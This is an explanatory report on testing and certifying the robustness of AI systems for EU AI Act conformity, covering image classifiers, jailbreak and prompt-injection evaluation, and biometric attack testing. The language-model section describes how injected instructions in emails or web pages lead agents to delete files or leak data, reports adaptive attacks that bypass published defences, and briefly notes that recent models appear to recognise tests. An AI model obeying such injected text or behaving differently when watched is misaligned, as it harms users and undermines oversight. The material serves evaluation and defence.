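A robustness certificate covers every allowed change to an input, including changes that no attack has tried. A tester can get one by calculating how much those changes could alter a network's output, or by adding random noise to many copies of the input and taking the network's most common prediction.

### Proving robustness by bounding the output

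Formal verification software starts with the set of all allowed inputs and calculates limits on every neuron's value, layer by layer. These limits give a lower bound on the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If that bound is above zero, no allowed input changes the label.

The first limits are often too loose to prove anything. Take an invented network with a single input $x$, which the attacker may set anywhere between −1 and 1. It has two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and its margin is $m$:

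$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad m=1.5-h_1-h_2.$$

Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1. The two neurons can't both be 1, because $x$ can't be positive and negative at once. Software that bounds each neuron separately can't rule out that case, in which the margin would be −0.5, so it splits the problem in two. If $x\ge0$, then $h_2=0$ and the margin is at least 0.5. If $x\le0$, then $h_1=0$ and the margin is also at least 0.5. These cases cover every allowed input, so the network is robust.

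Researchers call this method branch and bound. If the limit for one case is still below zero, the software splits that case again on another neuron and also searches for a counterexample. For networks built from neurons like these, it would eventually find a proof or a counterexample. But 30 unsettled neurons can produce about a billion cases, so the software often runs out of time first.

The best tools use linear functions of the input instead of plain intervals, which gives tighter limits. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 verification competition described by Ladner and colleagues. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. A new tool called Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, so good verification software may be getting easier to produce.

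A proof is only as reliable as the software that produces it. The competition's organisers recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. α,β-CROWN had one and Agate had 955. Agate's developer attributes its total partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy in which the tool writes out its proof and a separate, reliable program checks it. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

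Rounding is another source of error. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a real product rounds at every step. An image very close to the decision boundary could therefore have a valid robustness proof and still get the wrong label on the product's hardware.

### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

In randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

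Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If an attacker moves the image by a straight-line distance $r$, the noisy copies of the old and new images still overlap, so $p$ cannot drop suddenly. In the worst case it falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The label keeps its majority as long as this value is above one half, which means as long as $r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The tester can only estimate $p$, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit $p_L$:

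$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_L).$$

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general formula with a separate limit for the runner-up class. It reduces to this one if that limit allows the runner-up all the remaining votes.

Suppose $\sigma=0.5$, all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, and the tester accepts an error probability of 0.001. Then

$$p_L=0.001^{1/100{,}000}\approx0.99993,\qquad \Phi^{-1}(p_L)\approx3.81,\qquad R\approx1.91.$$

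With 99.9% confidence, no change shorter than 1.91, the certified radius, alters the result of the vote. If 1,000 of the copies had disagreed, the radius would be about 1.1. Using more copies helps little, since even a million unanimous votes would raise the radius only to 2.17.

The radius is a straight-line distance, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, so it can't be compared directly with a claim about the largest change per pixel. A grey X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values. Changing every one of them by 4/255 moves the image a distance of 3.5, well outside the certified radius of 1.91, which covers changes of only about two steps of 1/255 per pixel. To cover the X-ray company's four steps, even with unanimous votes, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.92, which is almost the whole range from black to white and would hide faint signs of disease. A CIFAR-10 image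 has far fewer values, so the same radius covers changes of more than eight steps per pixel.

The certificate also applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, so a company that wants to rely on it has to sell the voting version. Each certificate takes 100,000 runs of the network. Cullen and colleagues point out that a provider can spread these runs over many processors, each of which needs only enough memory to hold the model.

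Another approach limits how quickly the network's scores can change as the input changes, for every possible input. It can be ten times faster than smoothing, but it works with fewer network designs and often certifies smaller distances.

### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leading network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack. The best certified accuracy in the competition report is 35.49%, for a network that Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art. The gap is 38 percentage points, but the figures come from different networks.

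The competition report gives enough data to calculate how much of the gap comes from missing proofs. Before the contest, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images for six networks. The last column of the table adds the undecided images to the certified ones, which gives the highest possible robust accuracy.

| Network | Budget | Clean | Certified | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
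|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
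| TinyImageNet, wide | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

For the first network, missing proofs account for at most 1.34 points of the gap. Most of the gap therefore reflects a real difference between the networks, unless the RobustBench leader is far less robust than attacks suggest. Its 73.71% is only an upper bound, but its true robust accuracy would have to be half that for it to be no more robust than the certified network.

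The main disadvantage of making the network certifiable is a loss of clean accuracy. Its developers trained it to keep the limits on its neurons tight, and it classifies only 57.19% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 93.68% for the RobustBench leader and 99.50% for the best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy, but much less. Bunzel compared 96 defended CIFAR-10 networks with undefended ones of the same or similar design and found an average loss of 7.59 points at 8/255. Few companies would accept a classifier that is wrong on 43% of ordinary inputs in exchange for proofs on 35%, though the trade is more reasonable at 2/255.

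Formal certification also takes computing time. Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 tasks reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer, using almost 35 days of machine time in total. Widening the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 more than doubled the share of undecided images. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but the proofs don't establish which has the higher robust accuracy.

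Model size also limits formal verification. One benchmark in the competition uses two vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their perturbation budget is 1/255. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems allow changes to only one pixel.

Smoothing works with almost any network, so it avoids this limit. But Chistyakova and Pautov warn that in medical diagnosis, smoothing could make the system much slower or less accurate on ordinary images, so they expect developers to look for alternatives to certified methods.

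### Which access each method needs

A notified body can ask for the weights only as a last resort, so it matters whether queries alone are enough to certify a system. Certifying an arbitrary classifier this way is practically impossible, because a robust classifier and a vulnerable one can give the same answers to every query the tester sends.

SobolBox, a black-box tool in the competition, shows the difficulty. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if those outputs stay within the limits. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It also does not handle networks with more than 21,201 inputs, which is less than half the number of pixels in the X-ray above.

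Randomised smoothing avoids the problem because its mathematics works for any classifier, as long as the tester knows how the system adds noise and counts votes. The tester still needs the label of each noisy copy or the vote counts, because the final label alone does not show how close the vote was. At ten queries per second, certifying 400 X-rays with 100,000 noisy copies each would take 46 days, so the provider would probably have to run the test on its own servers. If an assessor adds the noise and counts the votes for a product that normally classifies each image once, the certificate covers the assessor's set-up and not the product.

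| Method | Access the tester needs | What a positive result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation with case splitting | Architecture and weights | This network at this input |
| Limits on how fast scores change | Architecture and weights, usually with special training | This network at this input |
| Randomised smoothing | Labels for very many noisy copies | The voting system at this input, with a small error probability |
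| Black-box attack | Labels or scores | One counterexample for each success |

A provider could also run the verification software and give the assessor the results. To check the proofs independently, the assessor would still need a program with access to the weights, but that program could run on the provider's computers.

### Why a certificate does not make a system secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their main point is that a certificate gives a distance around an input within which the predicted class stays the same, whether or not the prediction is right. In an extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same label would be certified on every input. Suppose someone has altered an X-ray so that the classifier labels it "clear". If the altered image lies far enough from the decision boundary, the software will certify the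 wrong label, so a hospital should not treat a certificate as a sign that a file is untampered.

This objection is strongest when a system issues certificates during use, because nobody then knows the correct label. In a conformity test, the tester starts with unaltered, labelled images, and certified accuracy counts only correct predictions. But if 90% of the test X-rays are clear, software that always answers "clear" still has a certified accuracy of 90%. The tester should therefore report certified accuracy separately for each class.

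Cullen and colleagues also object that certificates are narrow. A proof for one distance measure may not cover changes that are much smaller by another, as in the X-ray example, and rotations usually fall outside both. Attack tests have the same weakness, so the allowed changes need to be chosen carefully whatever the method.

Certificates can also help attackers, who can use a published radius to rule out part of their search. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing the radius only to people with trusted access to the model. A public test report could give the certified accuracy and leave out the radius for each image.

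Their last concern is how people understand the word "guarantee". A company that believes its model is certifiably safe may drop other protections, and the certificate becomes what they call security theatre. They accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but think a false sense of security is the likelier result. They also consider the objection that certification is still a research tool for experts, and answer that experts need to know its limits too and that non-technical managers may rely on the results.

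Mangal and colleagues argued for certification in 2023. They consider robustness to small changes a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses, and they value proofs because proofs end the cycle in which a new attack breaks each new defence. They also suggest there may be no fundamental trade-off between accuracy, robustness and certifiability. The competition figures show a large trade-off in current networks, though better training could reduce it.

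The two positions are compatible if an assessor treats a certificate as evidence only of the property it proves. Proofs at 4/255 would support the X-ray company's claim about small pixel changes, but they would not show that the product can detect a forged file or handle a rotated image.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks of formal methods

Part 2 of the international series on neural-network robustness, which gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, sets out a method for using such proofs. The 2022 draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), describes three steps:

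1. Define the system in a model that captures all its possible behaviour.
2. State the requirement mathematically.
3. Apply a formal method, which gives a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

The user also has to define the domain, the set of possible inputs. For face recognition, this could include the smallest face size and the range of camera angles. The draft has criteria for stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. Stability is the closest to adversarial robustness, because it concerns whether the output stays the same when the input changes. Sensitivity concerns how much the output varies.

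The draft covers the whole life cycle. During validation, users check parts of the input domain and measure the effect of disturbances. Once the system is in use, they monitor whether its robustness changes. Monitoring would matter for the X-ray company because updating the weights invalidates every earlier proof.

The draft lists solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking as suitable methods. Bound propagation fits this list well. The draft has no separate heading for randomised smoothing, so a company that relied on it would have to explain why a proof with an error probability is acceptable. According to the draft, formal methods complement statistical testing but can be hard to apply to large systems.

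### ProSAC and guarantees about named attacks

Some researchers use "certification" to mean a statistical guarantee about particular attacks. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that provides such a guarantee for white-box and black-box attacks, and presents it as a tool for complying with the AI Act.

The tester fixes one attack, a distance measure, a perturbation budget and a finite list $\Lambda$ of attack settings, such as step sizes and numbers of steps. For a setting $\lambda$, let $A_\lambda(X)$ be the altered version of a random input $X$ with correct label $Y$. The risk under the worst setting is

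$$R^*=\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\Pr\big[f(X)=Y\ \text{and}\ f(A_\lambda(X))\ne Y\big].$$

Feng and colleagues call a model $(\alpha,\zeta)$-safe if it passes a test with this property:

$$\text{if }R^*>\alpha,\ \text{then}\ \Pr[\text{the test declares the model safe}]\le\zeta.$$

With $\alpha=10\%$ and $\zeta=5\%$, a model whose risk is above 10% has at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance that a passing model is safe is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how many of the submitted models are unsafe.

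The tester runs the attack on $n$ random inputs that the developer did not use for training. If setting $\lambda$ breaks $k$ of them and $k/n$ is below $\alpha$, the p-value is

$$p_\lambda=\min\Big\{e^{-n\,h(k/n,\,\alpha)},\ \ e\cdot\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le k\big]\Big\},$$

$$h(a,b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

This is an upper limit on the chance of so few successes if the true risk were $\alpha$. The model passes only if the largest p-value over all settings is at most $\zeta$. With 1,000 images and the values above, the model fails if the most damaging setting breaks more than 80 images.

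Trying every setting can take a long time, so Feng and colleagues use a search method that tests promising settings first. The method averages the p-values it finds, which could understate the largest one. They compensate with a stricter pass mark, but their proof defines it only up to unknown constants, so a tester can't calculate it exactly. In one experiment with 100 settings, the search gave a more cautious result than trying them all. In a legal dispute, running every setting on a short list would be easier to defend.

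ProSAC improves on an ordinary attack test because the provider can't pass by choosing weak settings from the list. Its guarantee doesn't cover other attacks, larger budgets or individual images. Feng and colleagues found that white-box attacks did more damage than black-box ones even with smaller budgets, so a model could pass under a black-box attack and fail under a white-box one. The test also doesn't limit how often it rejects a safe model.

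Risk is the number of broken images divided by the number of all images, including those the model gets wrong without an attack. A classifier with 8% clean accuracy would therefore always have a risk below 10%. As with the attack success rate, the tester needs a separate requirement for clean accuracy.

### Combining proofs and attacks

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacked accuracy is an upper bound. Suppose a network has 40% certified accuracy and 62% attacked accuracy on the same images, under the same distance measure and perturbation budget. An assessor can then compare both figures with the required robust accuracy:

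| Required robust accuracy | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Below the certified 40% | Met |
| 50% | Between 40% and 62% | Undecided |
| 65% | Above the attacked 62% | Missed |

These decisions are exact for the test images, provided the proofs and counterexamples are valid. If the requirement covers all images the system will meet in use, the assessor must allow for sampling error. With 1,000 random images, the one-sided 95% limits are about 37.4% (lower) for the certified figure and 64.5% (upper) for the attacked figure, so all three decisions stand. With only 100 images, the limits are about 32% and 70%, and all three requirements become undecided.

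More work can settle the middle case. Out of 1,000 images, the verification software has certified 400, and the network misclassified 380 either before or after the attack. The other 220 are undecided. If the required share is 50%, the assessor must certify 100 more images to show that the network meets it, or find 121 more that the network misclassifies under attack to show that it does not. Running the software for another 1,000 seconds on each undecided image would take up to 61 hours. A stronger attack on the same images might be quicker.

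It makes sense to run the verification first and then focus the attacks on the images without a certificate. The assessor should also attack a few certified images as a check. If one of those attacks succeeds within the budget, there is a fault in the proof, the attack software or the way the product handles the file, and the assessor has to find it before relying on any of the results.

For the X-ray company, proofs could replace the attack test. If the software certified 388 of 400 randomly chosen, correctly classified X-rays at 4/255, no attacker could break more than 12 of them within that limit. That would support the 5% claim at 95% confidence, however many queries the attacker had. But a white-box attack that broke 40 of the X-rays would not refute the claim, which is about a black-box attacker with 1,000 queries.

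A ProSAC result can't turn an undecided case into a pass, because the undecided images may be vulnerable to an attack the test didn't include. The result would be enough only if the requirement named the attacks the system has to withstand.

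## Language models and other open-ended systems

An X-ray classifier has two possible answers, and a tester can measure every change to its input. A language model takes and returns free text, so the tester first has to decide what counts as a failure. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to give a harmful answer that its developer trained it not to give. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material the model processes for its user, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows the instruction. Prompt injection is most dangerous in AI agents, which act through software tools and could delete files or send private data to a stranger.

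### Limiting the attacker without a perturbation budget

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the distance between texts, which they would need to set a perturbation budget. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning by changing only a few letters, and a complete rewording can leave the meaning intact. Someone who wants a harmful answer also has no reason to keep the prompt close to an original text.

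Testers therefore set other limits on attackers, such as which part of the text they can write, what they know and how many attempts they get. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which participants could fill in one fixed part of a document, web page or file. Participants saw the agent's earlier conversation and knew which harmful action to trigger, which is more than most real attackers know.

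Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a threat model for jailbreaks by three things: a criterion $s$ for what counts as harmful, a distribution $\mathcal D$ of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. If $R$ is the model's response to an attack based on request $P$, the success probability for one attempt is

$$\alpha=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal D}\big[s(R,P)=1\big].$$

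A real test substitutes a list of requests for $\mathcal D$ and a grader for $s$, and the measured rate is a good estimate of $\alpha$ only if both substitutes are good. Chouldechova and colleagues add that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. They liken a common mistake in jailbreak research to comparing two medical treatments using two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other.

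### Grader error and repeated attempts

In prompt injection tests, a program can often check whether the agent took the forbidden action. Judging whether an answer is harmful is harder, and most testers use another AI model to do it because human graders are slow and expensive.

These graders make many mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares them with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task found 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. When three general chat models flagged an answer, they were right about as often as the classifier, but they found only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers.

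*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four automated graders did little better than chance at matching human labels of responses to attacks. The test was hard because people had labelled only responses that another automated grader had already flagged, which left out most obvious refusals. But flagged responses determine a reported success rate. Combining several graders did not solve the problem, since they often made the same mistakes.

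Graders can also disagree about whether an attack partly succeeded. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two graders judged the same 14,560 runs of an AI agent. The first counted 819 complete successes for the attacker and the second counted 772. Including partial successes, the totals were 1,117 (7.7%) and 1,832 (12.6%). If a standard allowed at most 10% of runs to end in complete or partial success for the attacker, the agent would pass under the first grader and fail under the second.

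An invented example shows how grader error combines with repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt has a $q=1\%$ chance of producing a harmful answer. The grader catches $r=97\%$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags $u=3\%$ of harmless ones. The chance that it flags an answer is

$$g=rq+u(1-q)\approx3.9\%,$$

so only about a quarter of the flagged answers are harmful. If the tester makes $N$ attempts at each request and counts the request as broken when the grader flags any answer, the reported rate is $1-(1-g)^N$. The true rate is $1-(1-q)^N$.

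| Attempts per request | True rate | Reported rate | Reported rate for a model that never gives a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 33.1% | 26.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 98.2% | 95.2% |

Even with a perfect grader, the attack success rate against the same model could be 1% or 63%, depending on the number of attempts. With this grader and 100 attempts, the test can barely distinguish a model that fails on most requests from one that never fails.

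*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false alarms by multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that are harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N, an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, from the highest success rate to the lowest. However, the correction can understate how often an attacker could succeed. In the example, it would reduce 98.2% to about 24%, the share of requests for which the *first* flagged answer is harmful, but an attacker who kept trying could succeed on 63%. If people checked every flagged answer, about four per request, they would find a harmful one for 62% of the requests.

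The table also assumes that all requests are equally likely to succeed. If the attack always worked on 1% of requests and never on the others, the true success rate would stay at 1% after any number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The average success rate for one attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual requests became much more varied. A tester therefore can't calculate the result for 100 attempts from the average for one attempt. The tester needs to publish the number of attempts and successes for each request.

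### Adaptive attacks on published defences

As with image classifiers, many defences for language models look strong until someone designs an attack for them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They attacked each defence using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search or human attackers, depending on which seemed most promising.

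| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Filters that look for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for three; 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks based on information hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 95% for MELON |

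Earlier evaluations were often weak because they used a fixed list of old attacks. Only 2% of the attacks from such a list succeeded against MetaSecAlign, but 96% of those that an automated search adapted to it did. Against MELON, the search's attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how the defence worked and 95% with it.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. A typical person may not outperform the software, since one success by anyone in the group was enough. Still, the result shows that a test with automated attacks alone can miss weaknesses that people find.

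These results refute claims that the defences are robust, but they do not show how much effort each one takes to break. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker large computing resources. One gradient attack they describe makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries for a single short piece of text. In the tests of filters, the attacker could also see the filter's confidence score, which a commercial service might hide. A provider that claims protection only against attackers with 1,000 queries and no scores would need a separate test. The success rates come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

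### Results from public competitions in 2026

The competition described by Dziemian and colleagues covered agents that call software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Gray Swan, a security company, ran it with AI developers and the UK and US government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

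The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a 0.5% attack success rate for a model that attackers had beaten in 35% of the scenarios tested.

The weaknesses of Claude Opus 4.5 seem to have been concentrated in certain scenarios. It faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios would have remained unbroken after that many attempts, but 24 did. The difference may be partly because participants chose their own scenarios and tried some more often than others.

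Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of real-world security. The attackers had unusually good information, which makes the rates too high for many real situations, and a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results. However, an agent that reads thousands of documents a day gives an attacker many chances, even at a 0.5% success rate. The models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the newest ones.

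The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Of these, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. None of the attacks that had first succeeded against Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while those that had first succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A strong model would therefore easily pass a standard that tested new models with a list of attacks on weak ones.

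Some attacks failed when rerun, even against the model they had originally worked on. An altered X-ray normally gets the same wrong label each time, but a language model's answer to the same text can vary, so one failed rerun does not disprove the original finding. The tester should keep the full record of the successful run, repeat the attack with the same text a fixed number of times, and report how often it works.

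Developers now use these competitions in their own reports. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the developer Reflection, describes the same contest, which Gray Swan had already repeated several times that year. Reflection also co-sponsors a three-week contest with prizes for successful injections. Its stated aim is to improve future models and safeguards, which is more modest than showing that a model is secure.

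Dziemian and colleagues mainly report successes per attempt and scenarios broken, not the time or cost of a first success, which would often be more useful to an assessor. "One success in 200 attempts" could mean an afternoon's work for a beginner or a month's work for a specialist.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* explicitly requires adversarial testing, which Article 15 does not. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could have large effects across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to find and reduce systemic risks. According to *Recital 114*, they can do this internally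 or through independent outsiders.

These duties have applied since August 2025, more than two years before Article 15 takes effect. Nolte and colleagues point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that Article 55 requires only cybersecurity, which they take to include protection against jailbreaks, and not robustness to accidental faults. Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, while Article 15 requires an "appropriate" one. It is unclear whether the difference matters, since the French and German versions use the same word for both. A high-risk system built on a general-purpose model must also meet Article 15.

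Article 55 does not specify an attack or set an acceptable success rate. A harmonised standard could do so, but according to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. Until a standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice or show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

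The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice on systemic risk, is voluntary but detailed. Companies that sign it agree to do the following:

- *Test the safeguards.* They check whether safeguards hold under attacks such as jailbreaks and retraining, and whether their effectiveness could change. The test has to match the skills and resources of the people likely to misuse the model.
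- *Give testers enough access and time.* This can include gradients, the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations.
- *Involve outsiders.* Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search. In the second case, the company has to allow for the extra uncertainty.
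- *Publish no false comfort to the regulator.* The report to the EU's AI Office must include all relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The access terms go well beyond those for high-risk systems, where a notified body can get the weights only as a last resort, but the Code's purpose is narrower. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of human control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A prompt injection that exposes one person's emails might not count as a systemic risk.

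### Red-team results in a safety argument

The Code requires a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, rather than a pass mark. The company must include a safety margin and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It can organise the justification as a safety case, a structured argument that divides a claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Red-teaming, in which specialists test the model by attacking it, can support some of these smaller claims.

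Suppose a developer argues that criminals are unlikely to get useful help from its model. The argument could have three parts:

1. A skilled attacker needs many hours to find a working jailbreak.
2. The developer's monitoring usually detects and blocks the attacker sooner.
3. The developer fixes any jailbreak that becomes public before many people can use it.

Red-teaming gives evidence for the first part. If specialists found two jailbreaks in 400 hours, the average would be one every 200 hours. With so few successes, that estimate is very uncertain. If jailbreaks turn up at a constant average rate, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with one as often as every 64 hours. The developer should therefore check whether its monitoring is fast enough for 64 hours, not only 200.

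The second and third parts need their own evidence, such as tests of the monitoring system and records of past repairs. The third matters because an attack that took many hours to find can take almost no effort to reuse. Dziemian and colleagues found one group of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If such an attack spreads, the difficulty of finding it no longer protects anyone.

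A successful attack does not necessarily defeat the whole argument. A jailbreak found after 300 hours is consistent with the first claim, while one found in ten minutes would seriously weaken it. The Code requires companies to update their report when they have reason to believe the justification has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident or a better evaluation method. Recent models also show signs of recognising tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

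### Certificates for language models

A proof would not depend on particular attackers, but the available proofs cover very limited changes. In 2023 Kumar and colleagues proposed a method for certifying a filter that screens requests before they reach the model. Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request, and an attacker tries to disguise it by adding up to $d$ words at the end. The system checks the full text, then removes the last word and checks again, and continues until it has removed $d$ words. One of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter will catch it whatever the attacker added.

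For up to 20 added words, this takes 21 checks. The number of checks rises quickly if the attacker can insert words anywhere. For a 20-word request with three insertions, the system has to check all 2,048 versions made by removing up to three of the 23 words. Each additional check could also block a harmless request by mistake.

The certificate does not cover rewording, the model's answers, or harmful requests that the filter fails to recognise in their original form. It offers little protection against prompt injection, because the attacker can write a new instruction instead of adding words to a known one.

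Limiting what an agent can do gives a more useful guarantee against injection. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict an agent's abilities and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. If the surrounding software prevents an email assistant from sending messages outside the company, a hidden instruction can't cause it to send one, even if the model follows the instruction. An assessor can check such a restriction by inspecting and testing ordinary software. The guarantee covers only the blocked action, and the restriction also prevents the assistant from writing to the company's customers.

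## Certification schemes that already rely on attack tests

Laboratories test fingerprint readers, face readers and bank cards for security certification by attacking them. A product can pass without a mathematical proof that it resists attack, as long as the attacks succeed rarely enough or not at all.

### Testing with fake faces and fingerprints

In a presentation attack, someone shows a mask, photograph or artificial finger to a biometric reader to pass as another person. The international standard for testing defences against these attacks is the second edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023). It groups fakes into species, which are sets of fakes made in the same way from the same materials, such as gelatin fingers that each copy a different person's print.

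The standard calculates a separate error rate for each species. If a tester presents fakes of species $s$ to the detector $N_s$ times and the detector accepts them as genuine $k_s$ times, the attack presentation classification error rate is

$$\mathrm{APCER}_s=\frac{k_s}{N_s}.$$

The overall figure for attackers of a given strength is the rate for the most successful species of fake they could use, not the average across species. A similar measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, covers the whole system, so an attack succeeds only if the fake also matches the victim's stored face or fingerprint.

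An example in the standard shows why averages mislead. Two detectors are tested on ten species of fake, each presented 100 times. The first catches every fake from nine species but none from the tenth, or 90% overall. The second catches 85% of each species. Despite the first detector's higher average, an attacker who learns about the tenth species can defeat it every time.

The standard describes several limits of such tests. Age, thickness, moisture and mixture all affect a fake finger, so current materials alone could yield tens of thousands of species. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still wouldn't apply to the next new material. A success rate above zero proves only that the fake can work, and a more skilled tester might get a higher rate. According to the standard, different laboratories may not reproduce each other's rates.

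### The FIDO pass marks

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, uses these methods in a certification programme with fixed pass marks. Version 4.1 of the rules, FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), sets out the test:

1. The laboratory enrols 15 people in the system.
2. It chooses six easy species of fake (Level A) and eight harder ones (Level B). It tailors four of the harder species to the product's technology.
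3. It makes one fake of each species for each person, 210 in all, and checks that they are good copies, for example by trying them on a reader with no defence against fakes.
4. It presents each fake in ten transactions. A transaction ends when the system accepts or rejects the user, and may include several attempts.

Each species therefore gets 150 transactions, and the whole test has 2,100.

| Product and level | Limit for each species | Successes allowed per species | Limit over all species |
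|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric component, levels 1 and 1+ | 15% | 22 of 150 | None |
| Biometric component, levels 2 and 2+ | 7% | 10 of 150 | None |
| Remote face verification, both levels | 7% | 10 of 150 | 4%, or 84 of 2,100 |

A system can meet the 7% limit even if it gives one of the 15 people no protection against one type of fake (a species). If that person's fake works all ten times and the others never work, the rate is 6.7%. Because results can cluster by person in this way, the 150 transactions provide less evidence than 150 independent trials would. Even if they were independent, ten successes would give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 11% on the success rate.

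For ordinary matching errors, FIDO compares an upper confidence limit on the error rate with the requirement, but for fakes it uses the measured rate. It expects vendors to aim for rates well below the requirement to avoid failing by chance.

The limits also apply to single transactions, and remote face verification must allow a user at most five transactions. If a fake had a 7% chance of success in each transaction and the results were independent, an attacker who used all five would succeed at least once about 30% of the time.

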